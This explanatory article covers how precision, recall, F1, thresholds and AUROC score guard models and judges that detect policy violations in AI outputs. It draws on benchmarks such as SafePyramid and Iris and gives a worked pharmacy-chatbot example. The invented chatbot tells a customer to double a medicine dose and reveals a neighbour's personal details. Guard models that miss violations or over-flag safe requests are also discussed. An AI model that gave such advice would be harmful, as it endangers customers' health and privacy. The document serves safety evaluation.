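# Precision, Recall and F1 for Judging Policy Violations in AI Outputs, and Their Limits in Safety Audits

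## How precision, recall and F1 score a judgement about a violation

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a classifier sorts items into two groups when one group matters more than the other. In AI safety, the items are usually a language model's outputs, and the group that matters more is the outputs that violate a policy, a written set of rules on what outputs may not contain or do. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flagged. F1 combines the two in one number. All three depend on reference labels, the answers taken as correct, which usually come from human raters and sometimes from another model.

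### Two tasks

Take an invented case. An online pharmacy runs a customer-service chatbot under a policy of four rules:

1. Do not tell a customer to change the dose of a prescription medicine.
2. Do not reveal another customer's personal details.
3. Do not insult a customer.
4. Do not promise a refund that staff have not approved.

A customer asks a chatbot about a missing parcel and mentions that her blood-pressure tablets no longer seem to work. The chatbot tells her to take two a day instead of one, and says the courier left her parcel with Mr Hale at number 14, who orders the same tablets.

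The violation judgement is the yes-or-no decision about whether this reply breaks the policy, and here the correct answer is yes. Violation item extraction means listing the rules the reply breaks (or, in some versions, the passages that break them), and the correct list is rules 1 and 2. The judge is the language model or classifier that makes the decision. A judge that answered "yes" because it mistook the chatbot's tone for an insult would get the violation judgement right but score zero on the extraction.

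Benchmarks use both tasks. *SafePyramid* (2026) contrasts the usual test, in which the judge labels a conversation safe or unsafe, with its own, in which the judge is given the rules and must identify the subset that the conversation violates. A list can be partly right, so scoring one requires extra conventions. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the prediction is a written description of the violation, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference description. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies the extraction task to the tests themselves, prompting a model to act as an "auditor" and list the ID of every policy item that a test scenario violates.

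Companies need to judge whether live traffic violates their policies. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI built to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. A judge like this, built to screen the inputs or outputs of a deployed system, is called a guard model. Safety auditors want to know how often and how badly a system breaks its policy, but they have more transcripts than anyone can read, so they rely on the same sort of judge.

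Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, derived the measure behind F1 to grade document searches. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the name to a 1992 conference on extracting facts from text, where it apparently stuck because someone confused the measure with a different function F in Van Rijsbergen's book. Researchers in content moderation later applied precision, recall and F1 to language models. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared GPT models with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, on these three scores and accuracy.

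### Four counts, five scores

Compare a judge's decision with the reference label and there are four possible outcomes:

- a true positive (TP): the judge flags an output that the reference calls a violation
- a false positive (FP): the judge flags an output that the reference calls compliant
- a false negative (FN): the judge passes an output that the reference calls a violation
- a true negative (TN): the judge passes an output that the reference calls compliant

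"True" and "false" mean agreement and disagreement with the reference, nothing deeper. The table of the four counts is the confusion matrix, and every score comes out of it:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Before calculating the scores, evaluators have to decide which labels count as violations and how to treat abstentions. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, merges low, middle and high risk into "unsafe" for its yes-or-no scores. It also counts an abstention as a false negative for the true class, so a judge that declines to answer on a real violation loses recall. Excluding abstentions would give the same judge a higher recall.

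In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report counts small enough to check by hand. Their method, ADVSAFE, trains reasoning models to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. They used Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, to measure how often jailbreaks still succeed. To test whether their results depended on that choice, they had a second judge, built on a DeepSeek model, relabel the 400 responses that an ADVSAFE-trained model gave to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

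| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 | 338 |
| Total | 49 | 351 | 400 |

With Llama Guard's labels as the reference, the DeepSeek judge has 36 true positives, 13 false positives, 26 false negatives and 325 true negatives. Accuracy is 361/400, or 90.25%. Precision is 36/49, or 73.5%. Recall is 36/62, or 58.1%. F1 is 72/111, or 64.9%, and the false-positive rate is 13/338, or 3.85%.

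The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. The first is the 13 wrong flags divided by the 338 compliant responses, or 3.85%. The second is the same 13 divided by all 49 flags, or 26.5%. The gap between the two depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are violations.

### What accuracy hides

The accuracy of 90.25% overstates how well the two judges agree about violations, because most of it comes from the 325 responses that neither judge flagged. Of the 75 responses that at least one judge flagged, both flagged 36, which is less than half. A judge that never flagged anything would match Llama Guard on 338 of the 400 responses, an accuracy of 84.5%. Two judges flagging at random, one at Llama Guard's rate and the other at the DeepSeek judge's, would be expected to agree on about 76% of responses.

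Shen and colleagues report the false-negative rate, 41.94%, alongside the agreement rate, and point out that most of the disagreement falls within the much smaller group of responses that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. Those 62 responses are the ones that matter in a safety test, and a reader who saw only the 90.25% agreement rate would miss that the second judge labelled 26 of them safe.

### What F1 adds to precision and recall

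F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average is. *Extraction of Keyphrases from Text*, an evaluation of four keyphrase algorithms, states that F1 never exceeds the average and falls below it in proportion to the square of the imbalance between precision and recall. The shortfall is (P − R)² / 2(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. In the ADVSAFE table, precision and recall are fairly close, so the average (65.8%) and F1 (64.9%) hardly differ.

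The simple average of precision and recall can be much higher than F1 when a judge does well on only one of them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through software tools, in cases where the text the model sees omits the facts that make an action a violation. One judge it tested was a filter that reacts almost only to explicit cues in that text. Against human-reviewed labels, the filter had a precision of 96.06% and a recall of 40.13%, which gives an average of 68.1% and an F1 of 56.61%. In *Watch Your Language*, Perspective API at a strict setting had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.05, meaning it missed 95% of the toxic comments. The average of those two scores is about 0.49, while the F1 is 0.1.

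Whether the harmonic mean is the right penalty is a separate question. Van Rijsbergen's argument assumed a user who would trade some precision for some recall, but less and less willingly as the trade went on. Christen and colleagues find the theoretical case for the harmonic mean weak, and note that many papers justify F1 by saying that everyone in the field uses it.

Van Rijsbergen also never assumed that the two kinds of error cost the same. The general measure has a weight, β, for a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision:

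Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

F1 is the F-score with β = 1. An auditor who worries more about missed violations than false alarms might set β = 2, which would lower the DeepSeek judge's score from 64.9% to 60.6% because its recall is lower than its precision. Papers on guard models mostly report F1, implicitly treating misses and false alarms as equally important.

### Swapping the judge and the reference

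The DeepSeek judge could equally supply the reference labels, with Llama Guard under test, because nothing in the ADVSAFE table establishes Llama Guard as the authority. Swapping their roles would turn the 26 false negatives into false positives and the 13 false positives into false negatives.

| Score | Llama Guard as reference | DeepSeek judge as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.25% | 90.25% |
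| Precision | 73.5% | 58.1% |
| Recall | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| F1 | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| False-positive rate | 3.85% | 7.41% |

Swapping which judge serves as the reference swaps precision and recall. The DeepSeek judge appears cautious and prone to missing violations when Llama Guard is the reference, while Llama Guard appears to flag too readily when the DeepSeek judge is the reference. Both descriptions come from the same 39 disagreements, and the counts cannot show which is more accurate.

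F1 stays the same when the two judges swap roles because it measures the overlap of two sets without regard to which is the reference. Van Rijsbergen designed it that way. His error measure E compares the set of relevant documents with the set that the search returned. It is the number of documents in exactly one of the sets, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes, and F1 is 1 − E. For the two judges, E is 39 / (62 + 49), or 35.1%, so F1 is 64.9%. With any β other than 1, the score depends on which judge is the reference. For example, F2 is 60.6% with Llama Guard as the reference and 69.8% with the roles reversed.

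Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, counts this symmetry as a defect. He points out that F1 is the same quantity as positive specific agreement, a statistic for comparing two raters of equal standing. Such a statistic makes little sense when one set of labels is the truth and the other comes from a machine under test. That is a fair complaint when the reference is a set of careful human labels. But in the ADVSAFE case, two models disagree and nobody has shown that either is right, so a statistic for raters of equal standing is roughly appropriate. The 64.9% is better read as a measure of how far the two judges agree about unsafe responses than as a grade for either.

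Because F1 measures overlap, it is also easy to apply to extraction. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, uses F1 to compare the words in the passage a guard model cites as evidence with those in the reference passage. The strongest guard model tested, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 86.1% on judging whether a final response was unsafe and 13.7% on identifying which words supported its decision.

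### What F1 leaves out

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. If another 2,925 harmless responses that both judges passed were added to the 400, TN would rise from 325 to 3,250. Accuracy would rise to 98.8% and the false-positive rate would fall to 0.4%, but precision, recall and F1 would not change. If all 325 true negatives were removed instead, accuracy would drop to 48%, while F1 would still be 64.9%.

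Ignoring true negatives, as F1 does, is convenient in document search, where the number of irrelevant pages left out matters little and may be hard to estimate. Christen and colleagues accept F1 for problems like this, where one class is very large and uninteresting, but reject it where mistakes on both classes matter. Judging policy violations has features of both kinds of problem. Compliant outputs are usually the large, uninteresting class, but when a guard model blocks one, a user is denied a legitimate request. Wu and colleagues therefore report the false-positive rate alongside F1, and find that some guard models, including Google's ShieldGemma series, block safe content far more often than they let unsafe content through.

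Because F1 ignores true negatives, a judge can score well by flagging everything when most cases are violations. Powers gives the example of "water", which is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always answers "noun" gets 100% recall and 90% precision, for an F1 of nearly 95%, even though it never identifies a verb. Safety tests can have a similarly high share of positives. Before the ADVSAFE training, Llama Guard classified 79.75% of the same model's HarmBench responses as unsafe. On a set with that share of violations, a judge that flagged every response would have an F1 of 88.7%.

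Some papers report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so that correct judgements of compliant outputs also count. In the ADVSAFE table, the F1 for "safe" is 94.3% and macro-F1 is 79.6%. That is almost 15 points above the F1 for "unsafe", from the same two judges and the same 400 responses. An "F1" in a results table is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which class or average it refers to.

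### The reference can be wrong

Van Rijsbergen wrote that relevance in document search "is a subjective notion", but he thought that experts disagreed too little to spoil the experiments. Gaps in the reference did more damage. Powers recalls that in the early TREC competitions for search systems, assessors read only the documents returned by at least one of an initial group of systems. If a later, better system found a relevant document outside that pool, the document counted against its precision.

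The 13 "false positives" in the ADVSAFE table may be errors of the same kind. If all 13 are real violations that Llama Guard missed, and the rest of its labels are right, the DeepSeek judge's precision is 100% rather than 73.5%, and its recall rises to 65.3%. Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt Llama Guard's labels. They tested five versions of it on final responses and got F1 scores between 34.7% and 66.0%. Three of the five mainly missed unsafe content, while Llama Guard 2 mainly flagged safe content. Shen and colleagues do not say which version they used, so the likely direction of its errors is unknown. The TRACE labels are themselves the majority vote of three language models, one of them from DeepSeek, and human annotators intervened only where the models' evidence failed a check.

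The second judge is less independent than it looks, because a DeepSeek model also wrote the reasoning and refusals that the ADVSAFE-trained model learned from. It also seems to apply a different standard from Llama Guard's. Shen and colleagues looked at 252 requests on which Llama Guard rated the response unsafe before training and safe afterward. The DeepSeek judge rated the new response safe in 246 cases, but it confirmed the change from unsafe to safe in only 146, because it rated the original response safe in the other 100. After reading samples, the researchers attributed this mainly to the DeepSeek judge's stricter standard for calling a response unsafe.

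The estimated rate of harmful help from the trained model depends more on the choice of reference than on the choice of score. Llama Guard's labels put the rate at 15.5% and the DeepSeek judge's at 12.25%. Even if both judges are right wherever they agree, the true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if only the 36 outputs flagged by both are violations, to 18.75%, if all 75 flagged by either are.

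## Choosing a threshold in the Iris and ResponseGuard tests

A guard model such as Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". Because a language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, evaluators can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score, as Chu, Wang and Huang did in *TWGuard* (2026). Other judges output a score directly. In both cases, the judge flags every output that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Hand, Christen and Ziyad, in *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024), describe a classifier as a way of scoring plus a choice of threshold. Precision, recall and F1 depend on both, so a judge that scores outputs well can still get poor results if its threshold is badly placed.

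### What moving the threshold does

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot sends 1,000 replies, of which 100 break the policy, and a judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. These are invented results for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Compliant replies flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 3 | 95% | 60% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
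| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 63 | 60% | 95% | 74% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged replies have lower scores and a larger share of them are compliant. When the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the judge flags 58 more replies, and only 15 of those are violations.

Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same F1, 73.6%. At 0.8 the judge misses 40 violations and wrongly flags 3 replies, while at 0.2 it misses 5 and wrongly flags 63. An auditor would want the low threshold, and a manager whose customers get blocked might want the high one. But F1 treats precision and recall alike, so 95% precision with 60% recall gives the same result as the reverse.

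Real results show a milder version of this. Chu and colleagues adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage and compared two versions with F1 scores of 96.5% and 96.2%. The first wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe prompts and the second 0.9%, but the test had only about 530 safe prompts, so these rates amount to roughly one wrong flag and five. When they counted the "controversial" label of another guard model, Qwen3Guard, as a violation, its F1 rose but its false-positive rate tripled.

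F-beta can separate judges with similar F1 scores because it gives a miss β² times the weight of a wrong flag, or four times the weight when β = 2. F2 is 64.8% at a threshold of 0.8 and 85.1% at 0.2, but with β = 0.5 the threshold of 0.8 scores higher. β is hard to choose because few teams have a reason to prefer β = 2 to β = 3, though they may have some idea of how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrong flag.

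### When the best F1 is not the cheapest

A team with such an idea can calculate the expected cost directly. If C_FP is the cost of a wrong flag, C_FN the cost of a miss and b the base rate, then:

Expected cost per output = C_FP × (1 − b) × false-positive rate + C_FN × b × (1 − recall)

For the 1,000 pharmacy replies, the total is C_FP × FP + C_FN × FN. If a pharmacist reads every flagged reply, and a missed violation is ten times as bad as the time wasted on a wrong flag, the total is 403 at a threshold of 0.8, 220 at 0.4 and 113 at 0.2. If the system instead blocks flagged replies automatically, most violations are mild insults, and blocking a legitimate reply is five times as bad as letting a violation through, the totals at the same thresholds are 55, 120 and 320.

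The threshold of 0.4 has the best F1, but it does not have the lowest weighted total of misses and wrong flags in either case. It has the lowest total of the three thresholds only if a miss counts as much as 0.85 to 2.9 wrong flags.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cost model and gives a rule for the threshold that minimizes cost. If scores are calibrated, so that 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are violations, for example, the best threshold is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). That is 0.09 for the pharmacist and 0.83 for the automatic block.

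The threshold that maximizes F1 follows a different rule. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, when scores are calibrated, this threshold is half the maximum F1. In the pharmacy example, the maximum F1 is 80%, at a threshold of 0.4.

Together, the two rules imply that choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 also sets how much weight a miss gets relative to a wrong flag. A threshold of 0.4 makes sense if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. For a weaker judge whose best F1 is 50%, the threshold falls to 0.25, which treats a miss as three times as bad. The weight depends on how good the judge is, which is unrelated to how much harm a violation does.

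### The usual threshold of 0.5

With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 is the best choice only if a miss and a wrong flag are equally bad, but it is the usual default for guard models. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested that default on 21,640 human-verified prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so a comparison at 0.5 would understate the F1 that both can reach.

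Lipton and colleagues' rule predicts a peak no higher than 0.5, but 0.1 is too low for calibrated scores because it would mean a best F1 of only 20%. In two of the benchmark's three parts, about half the items are harmful, so a judge that flagged everything there would already score about 67%. More likely, the two models' scores are too low, and items with a score of 0.1 are harmful much more often than one time in ten.

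By contrast, Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, gave nearly the same results across thresholds and tended to flag too much. Changing the threshold would have little effect if most of the model's scores were close to 0 or 1, because few items would be reclassified.

### Iris and a limit on wrong flags

A team that cannot agree on how to weigh missed violations against wrong flags may still know how many wrong flags it can handle. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models by setting each one to the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% or 10% of safe items, then counting the harmful items it catches. The comparison is meant for teams that review logged conversations, where every wrong flag takes a reviewer's time.

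Iris, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, reads a request or response once and outputs only 14 scores, one for each harm category in Reflection's policy. Reflection built it from the first 18 layers of its own 32-layer language model and trained it on about 60,000 records labelled by a panel of language models, plus 107,000 records with probabilities from a larger model. Whether Iris flags an item depends on its highest score. For most of the rival models, the researchers derived a score from the probabilities of the "violating" and "safe" verdicts.

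The main test has 3,195 requests, 1,479 of them harmful, and 4,338 responses, 1,040 of them harmful. These are some of the results for requests:

| Model | F1 at default | Safe requests flagged at default | Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | Harmful requests caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
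| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5% | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% |

Iris and the DeepSeek model have nearly the same F1, but at the 5% limit Iris catches 1,162 harmful requests and the DeepSeek model catches 689. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a guard model from OpenAI, catches 977, although its F1 is 12 points below the DeepSeek model's.

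This is partly because the default settings flag different shares of safe requests. OpenAI's guard model meets the 5% limit by default, while the DeepSeek model flags 8.6% and needs a higher threshold. Raising the threshold loses many correct flags, because the scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% lowers the maximum number of wrong flags from 171 to 85. With that change, the DeepSeek model lost 602 correct flags and Iris lost 148.

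The ranking also depends on which limit the team picks. On responses, Shieldstral, a small guard model from Mistral, catches 65.7% of harmful items at the 5% limit, while GLM-5.3-Flash catches 48.3%. At 10%, which is close to GLM's default, GLM catches more, 87.0% to Shieldstral's 76.3%.

Iris also catches the largest share of harmful responses, 93.2% at the 5% limit, but the comparison favored it because Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the test, while most of the other models had to apply the policy from a prompt. On public request benchmarks, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, Iris had an average F1 of 94.1% at its default setting and GLM had 94.2%.

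Results are also weaker in some categories than the overall figures. At the 5% limit, Iris catches 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, and three of the other models catch 65.6%. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same items they scored, which could have inflated the results. When they checked this by choosing thresholds on separate items, no model's result at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points.

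A limit on the false-positive rate does not determine precision, which also depends on how rare violations are. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set their thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since the false-positive rate there may differ from the rate in the test.

### Why a reasoning guard's scores get stuck

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) reports an extreme case of bunched scores. The paper introduces ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and sometimes an image, and outputs one probability without writing any text. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes about 238 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before each verdict. Their F1 scores on harmful responses were nearly the same, 77.3% for ResponseGuard and 76.6% for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, but ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds per verdict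 and GuardReasoner-VL-3B took ten seconds.

The scores behind those verdicts were very different. Na found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. When the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate, the guard's recall fell by about 90%.

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 safe items and 100 violations, and the guard gives a score of 1 to 80 of the violations and 30 of the safe items. A 1% limit on false positives allows ten wrong flags. A threshold of 1 flags all 110 items, including 30 safe ones, which breaks the limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Recall therefore falls from 80% at the default setting to zero under the limit. If the scores are very close to 1 but not exactly tied, a few violations may still score above the safe items, so the guard can keep a small part of its recall.

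In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) looked at how reasoning produces such scores. They stopped models after each token of reasoning and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Averaged over all the wrong flags, the probability climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. A plausible reading is that the final probability mostly reflects how well the verdict fits the argument the model has just written. If the argument ends by calling the prompt dangerous, an "unsafe" verdict is almost certain to follow, even if the prompt was borderline.

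The same study tested a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained for safety classification. When the model reasoned first, its default setting caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy. On HarmBench responses, the reasoning version's recall fell from 89.0% at its default setting to zero at the 1% limit. Asking models to state their confidence in words worked even worse, but combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept the advantages of both.

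Na tested only one reasoning guard, so the agreement with Chegini and colleagues matters. The Iris results only partly support them. At the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught 57.2% of harmful responses with less reasoning and 39.5% at its highest reasoning setting. The DeepSeek model also did better with less reasoning, but GLM-5.3-Flash did worse. Reasoning seems to be a common cause of pinned scores, but reducing it can also make a judge worse at telling violations from safe items.

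A judge with smoother scores still needs a well-chosen threshold. Na also ran ResponseGuard on answers sentence by sentence, to stop harmful answers before they were complete. At a threshold of 0.5, it cut off 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

### What the area under a curve leaves out

A curve can show the results at every threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The pharmacy judge's ROC curve passes through 60% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, 80% at 2.2% and 95% at 7%. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

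Papers often reduce a curve to the area under it. The area under a ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant output, with ties counting as half. AUROC is easy to interpret and helps when nobody yet knows which threshold a deployment will use. But Hand and colleagues warn that judges may rank differently by area than at the threshold a team eventually adopts.

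A judge can have a respectable AUROC and still catch no violations when its false-positive rate is limited to 1%. For example, a judge that gives only scores of 0 and 1, with 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false-positive rate, has an AUROC of 81%, but the only threshold that meets the 1% limit flags nothing.

Easy cases also inflate AUROC. Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, simulated a classifier that performed poorly on 1,000 difficult negatives, then added more and more easy negatives to the test. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.96, although the classifier did no better on the difficult ones. Padding a safety test with harmless small talk would inflate a judge's AUROC in the same way.

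*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rarity of violations is the wrong reason to choose the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), though many papers recommend it for that reason. AUROC gives every false positive the same weight. AUPRC divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of all outputs flagged at that threshold, so mistakes among the highest-scoring outputs count most. This suits a team that will read only those outputs. An auditor worried about missed violations needs a metric that gives more weight to mistakes among low-scoring outputs, because violations with low scores are the most likely to be missed.

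Neither area depends on calibration. Halving all of a judge's scores would leave both areas unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag almost nothing. Tasawong and colleagues used AUPRC as their main measure because it does not require a threshold, and they needed a separate analysis to find that 0.5 was a poor choice.

### Thresholds that stop working after an update

A threshold can also go wrong after deployment. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold.

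They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates to public models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, but AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In the test where the rate fell by at least half, a later Mistral update also cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUROC again changed little, from 0.978 to 0.973.

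AUROC does not detect the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for most of the drift.

The results may overstate the danger of a routine update. Eight of the ten large rises were in nine tests where the update usually turned a base model into a chat model. The other nine tests mostly covered later training steps and new versions of chat models. Among these, the rate at least doubled in two tests and at least halved in one. The two groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

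The deployer can correct the false-positive rate by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the nine tests where rises were most common, this brought the average rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% of prompts, against a target of 1%. Resetting the threshold needs no new labels, but it does not guarantee the old recall. For the Mistral chat update, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% at the reset threshold.

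### The case for F1

F1 has the advantage that it can be calculated without estimating how bad a false positive or a false negative is. Those estimates are hard to make, the people affected may disagree about them, and a benchmark's users will have different ones. F1 gives all of these users a single number to compare. Sumpter adds that easy negatives do not inflate F1 as they do AUROC, and that F1 often works well in practice.

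The usual reply is that using F1 also implies a judgement about the relative cost of errors. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a measure with an explicit cost ratio instead. Another objection, which Sumpter credits to Hand and Christen, is that F1 amounts to a weighted average of precision and recall whose weights depend on the judge, so two judges with the same F1 may have been scored with different weights. In the pharmacy example, recall gets 61% of the weight at a threshold of 0.8 and 39% at 0.2.

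Lipton and colleagues point out that when a threshold is chosen by F1, whether an output gets flagged can depend on the other outputs in the batch. This is strange, because whether a chatbot told a customer to double her dose, for example, does not depend on what it told anyone else. An output with a 10% chance of being a violation is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other output has a 50% chance, the best threshold rises to about a third, so the same output passes.

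These objections are strongest when F1 is the only basis for choosing a threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It uses this limit because users reportedly start ignoring or bypassing the detector above that rate. It also checks whether the same threshold gives a similar false-positive rate on each source of data, which an overall F1 would not show.

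A cost estimate doesn't have to be exact, either. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over a plausible range of cost ratios. Sometimes a team doesn't even need the average. If the pharmacy knows only that a miss costs between 3 and 50 times as much as a wrong flag, a threshold of 0.2 has the lowest cost of the three throughout that range.

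## Naming the broken rules in the SafePyramid benchmark

A threshold determines whether a judge flags an output. A team that wants to fix its chatbot, or explain to a customer why a filter blocked a reply, also needs to know which rules the output broke. Evaluators can score a judge's partly correct list of broken rules in several ways.

### Scoring a set of rules

The judge checks two replies from the pharmacy chatbot. The reply about the missing parcel breaks rule 1 (on changing doses) and rule 2 (on personal details). The judge catches the dose change but misses the privacy breach and wrongly flags the tone as insulting, so it lists rules 1 and 3. The other reply breaks rule 4 by promising a refund that staff have not approved, and the judge lists rule 4.

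If G is the reference set for a reply and P is the judge's set, the scores for that reply are:

- Precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, the share of listed rules that the reply broke
- Recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|, the share of broken rules that the judge listed
- F1 = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)
- Jaccard overlap = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, the number of rules in both sets divided by the number in either
- Exact match = 1 if the two sets are identical, and 0 otherwise

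| | Parcel reply | Refund reply | Average of the two | Pooled counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 1, 2 | 4 | | |
| Judge's set | 1, 3 | 4 | | |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 75% | 66.7% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% | 75% | 66.7% |
| F1 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 66.7% |
| Jaccard overlap | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | 50% | |

Macro averaging scores each reply and takes the plain average, so every reply has the same weight. Micro averaging first adds up the counts across replies (here 2 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative) and then applies each formula once, so replies with longer lists have more weight.

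"Macro-F1" can also mean the average of the F1 scores for each rule. In the example, F1 is 100% for rules 1 and 4 and 0% for rules 2 and 3, which averages to 50%. The same two answers can thus have an F1 of 50%, 66.7% or 75%, depending on the averaging method. Averaging over rules only makes sense if every case uses the same policy, because when each conversation has its own policy, rules with the same number are unrelated.

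Listing rule 3 instead of rule 2 counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. Under exact match, a list with one error scores the same as a list with five.

### Replies that break no rule

If a reply breaks no rule, G is empty and recall is 0/0. If the judge lists nothing, precision is 0/0. If both sets are empty, F1 and Jaccard overlap are also 0/0. A common convention is to give full marks when both sets are empty and zero when only one is. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention in the reward that trains its guard models.

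Suppose the pharmacy chatbot sends a third reply that breaks no rule, and the judge lists nothing. Exact match rises from 50% to 66.7%, and the average F1 per reply rises from 75% to 83.3%. Compliant replies can only lower pooled F1 or leave it unchanged. Here it stays at 66.7%, because the new reply adds only true negatives, but it would have dropped to 57.1% if the judge had wrongly listed a rule.

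### Three kinds of policy

ByteDance and the University of Melbourne released *SafePyramid* in June 2026. It has 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The judge gets one policy at a time.

- **Independent rules (L0).** The judge can check each rule separately. Policies average 16 rules, of which the chatbot breaks 5.5. About half of the rules are distractors, which fit the topic but do not apply to anything the chatbot did.
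- **Exceptions and conditions (L1).** The same rules appear again, along with new ones that waive or tighten them. Policies average 29 rules, with 6.3 broken.
- **Fictional frameworks (L2).** The policy uses invented regulations and terms, so the judge cannot rely on what it already knows about law or safety. Policies average 33 rules, with 6.8 broken.

In one conversation, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from smart-home devices without asking for consent each time, and says that some recordings include children. The chatbot outlines the steps for automatic storage. Under the independent rules, its answer breaks rule 17, which forbids such instructions.

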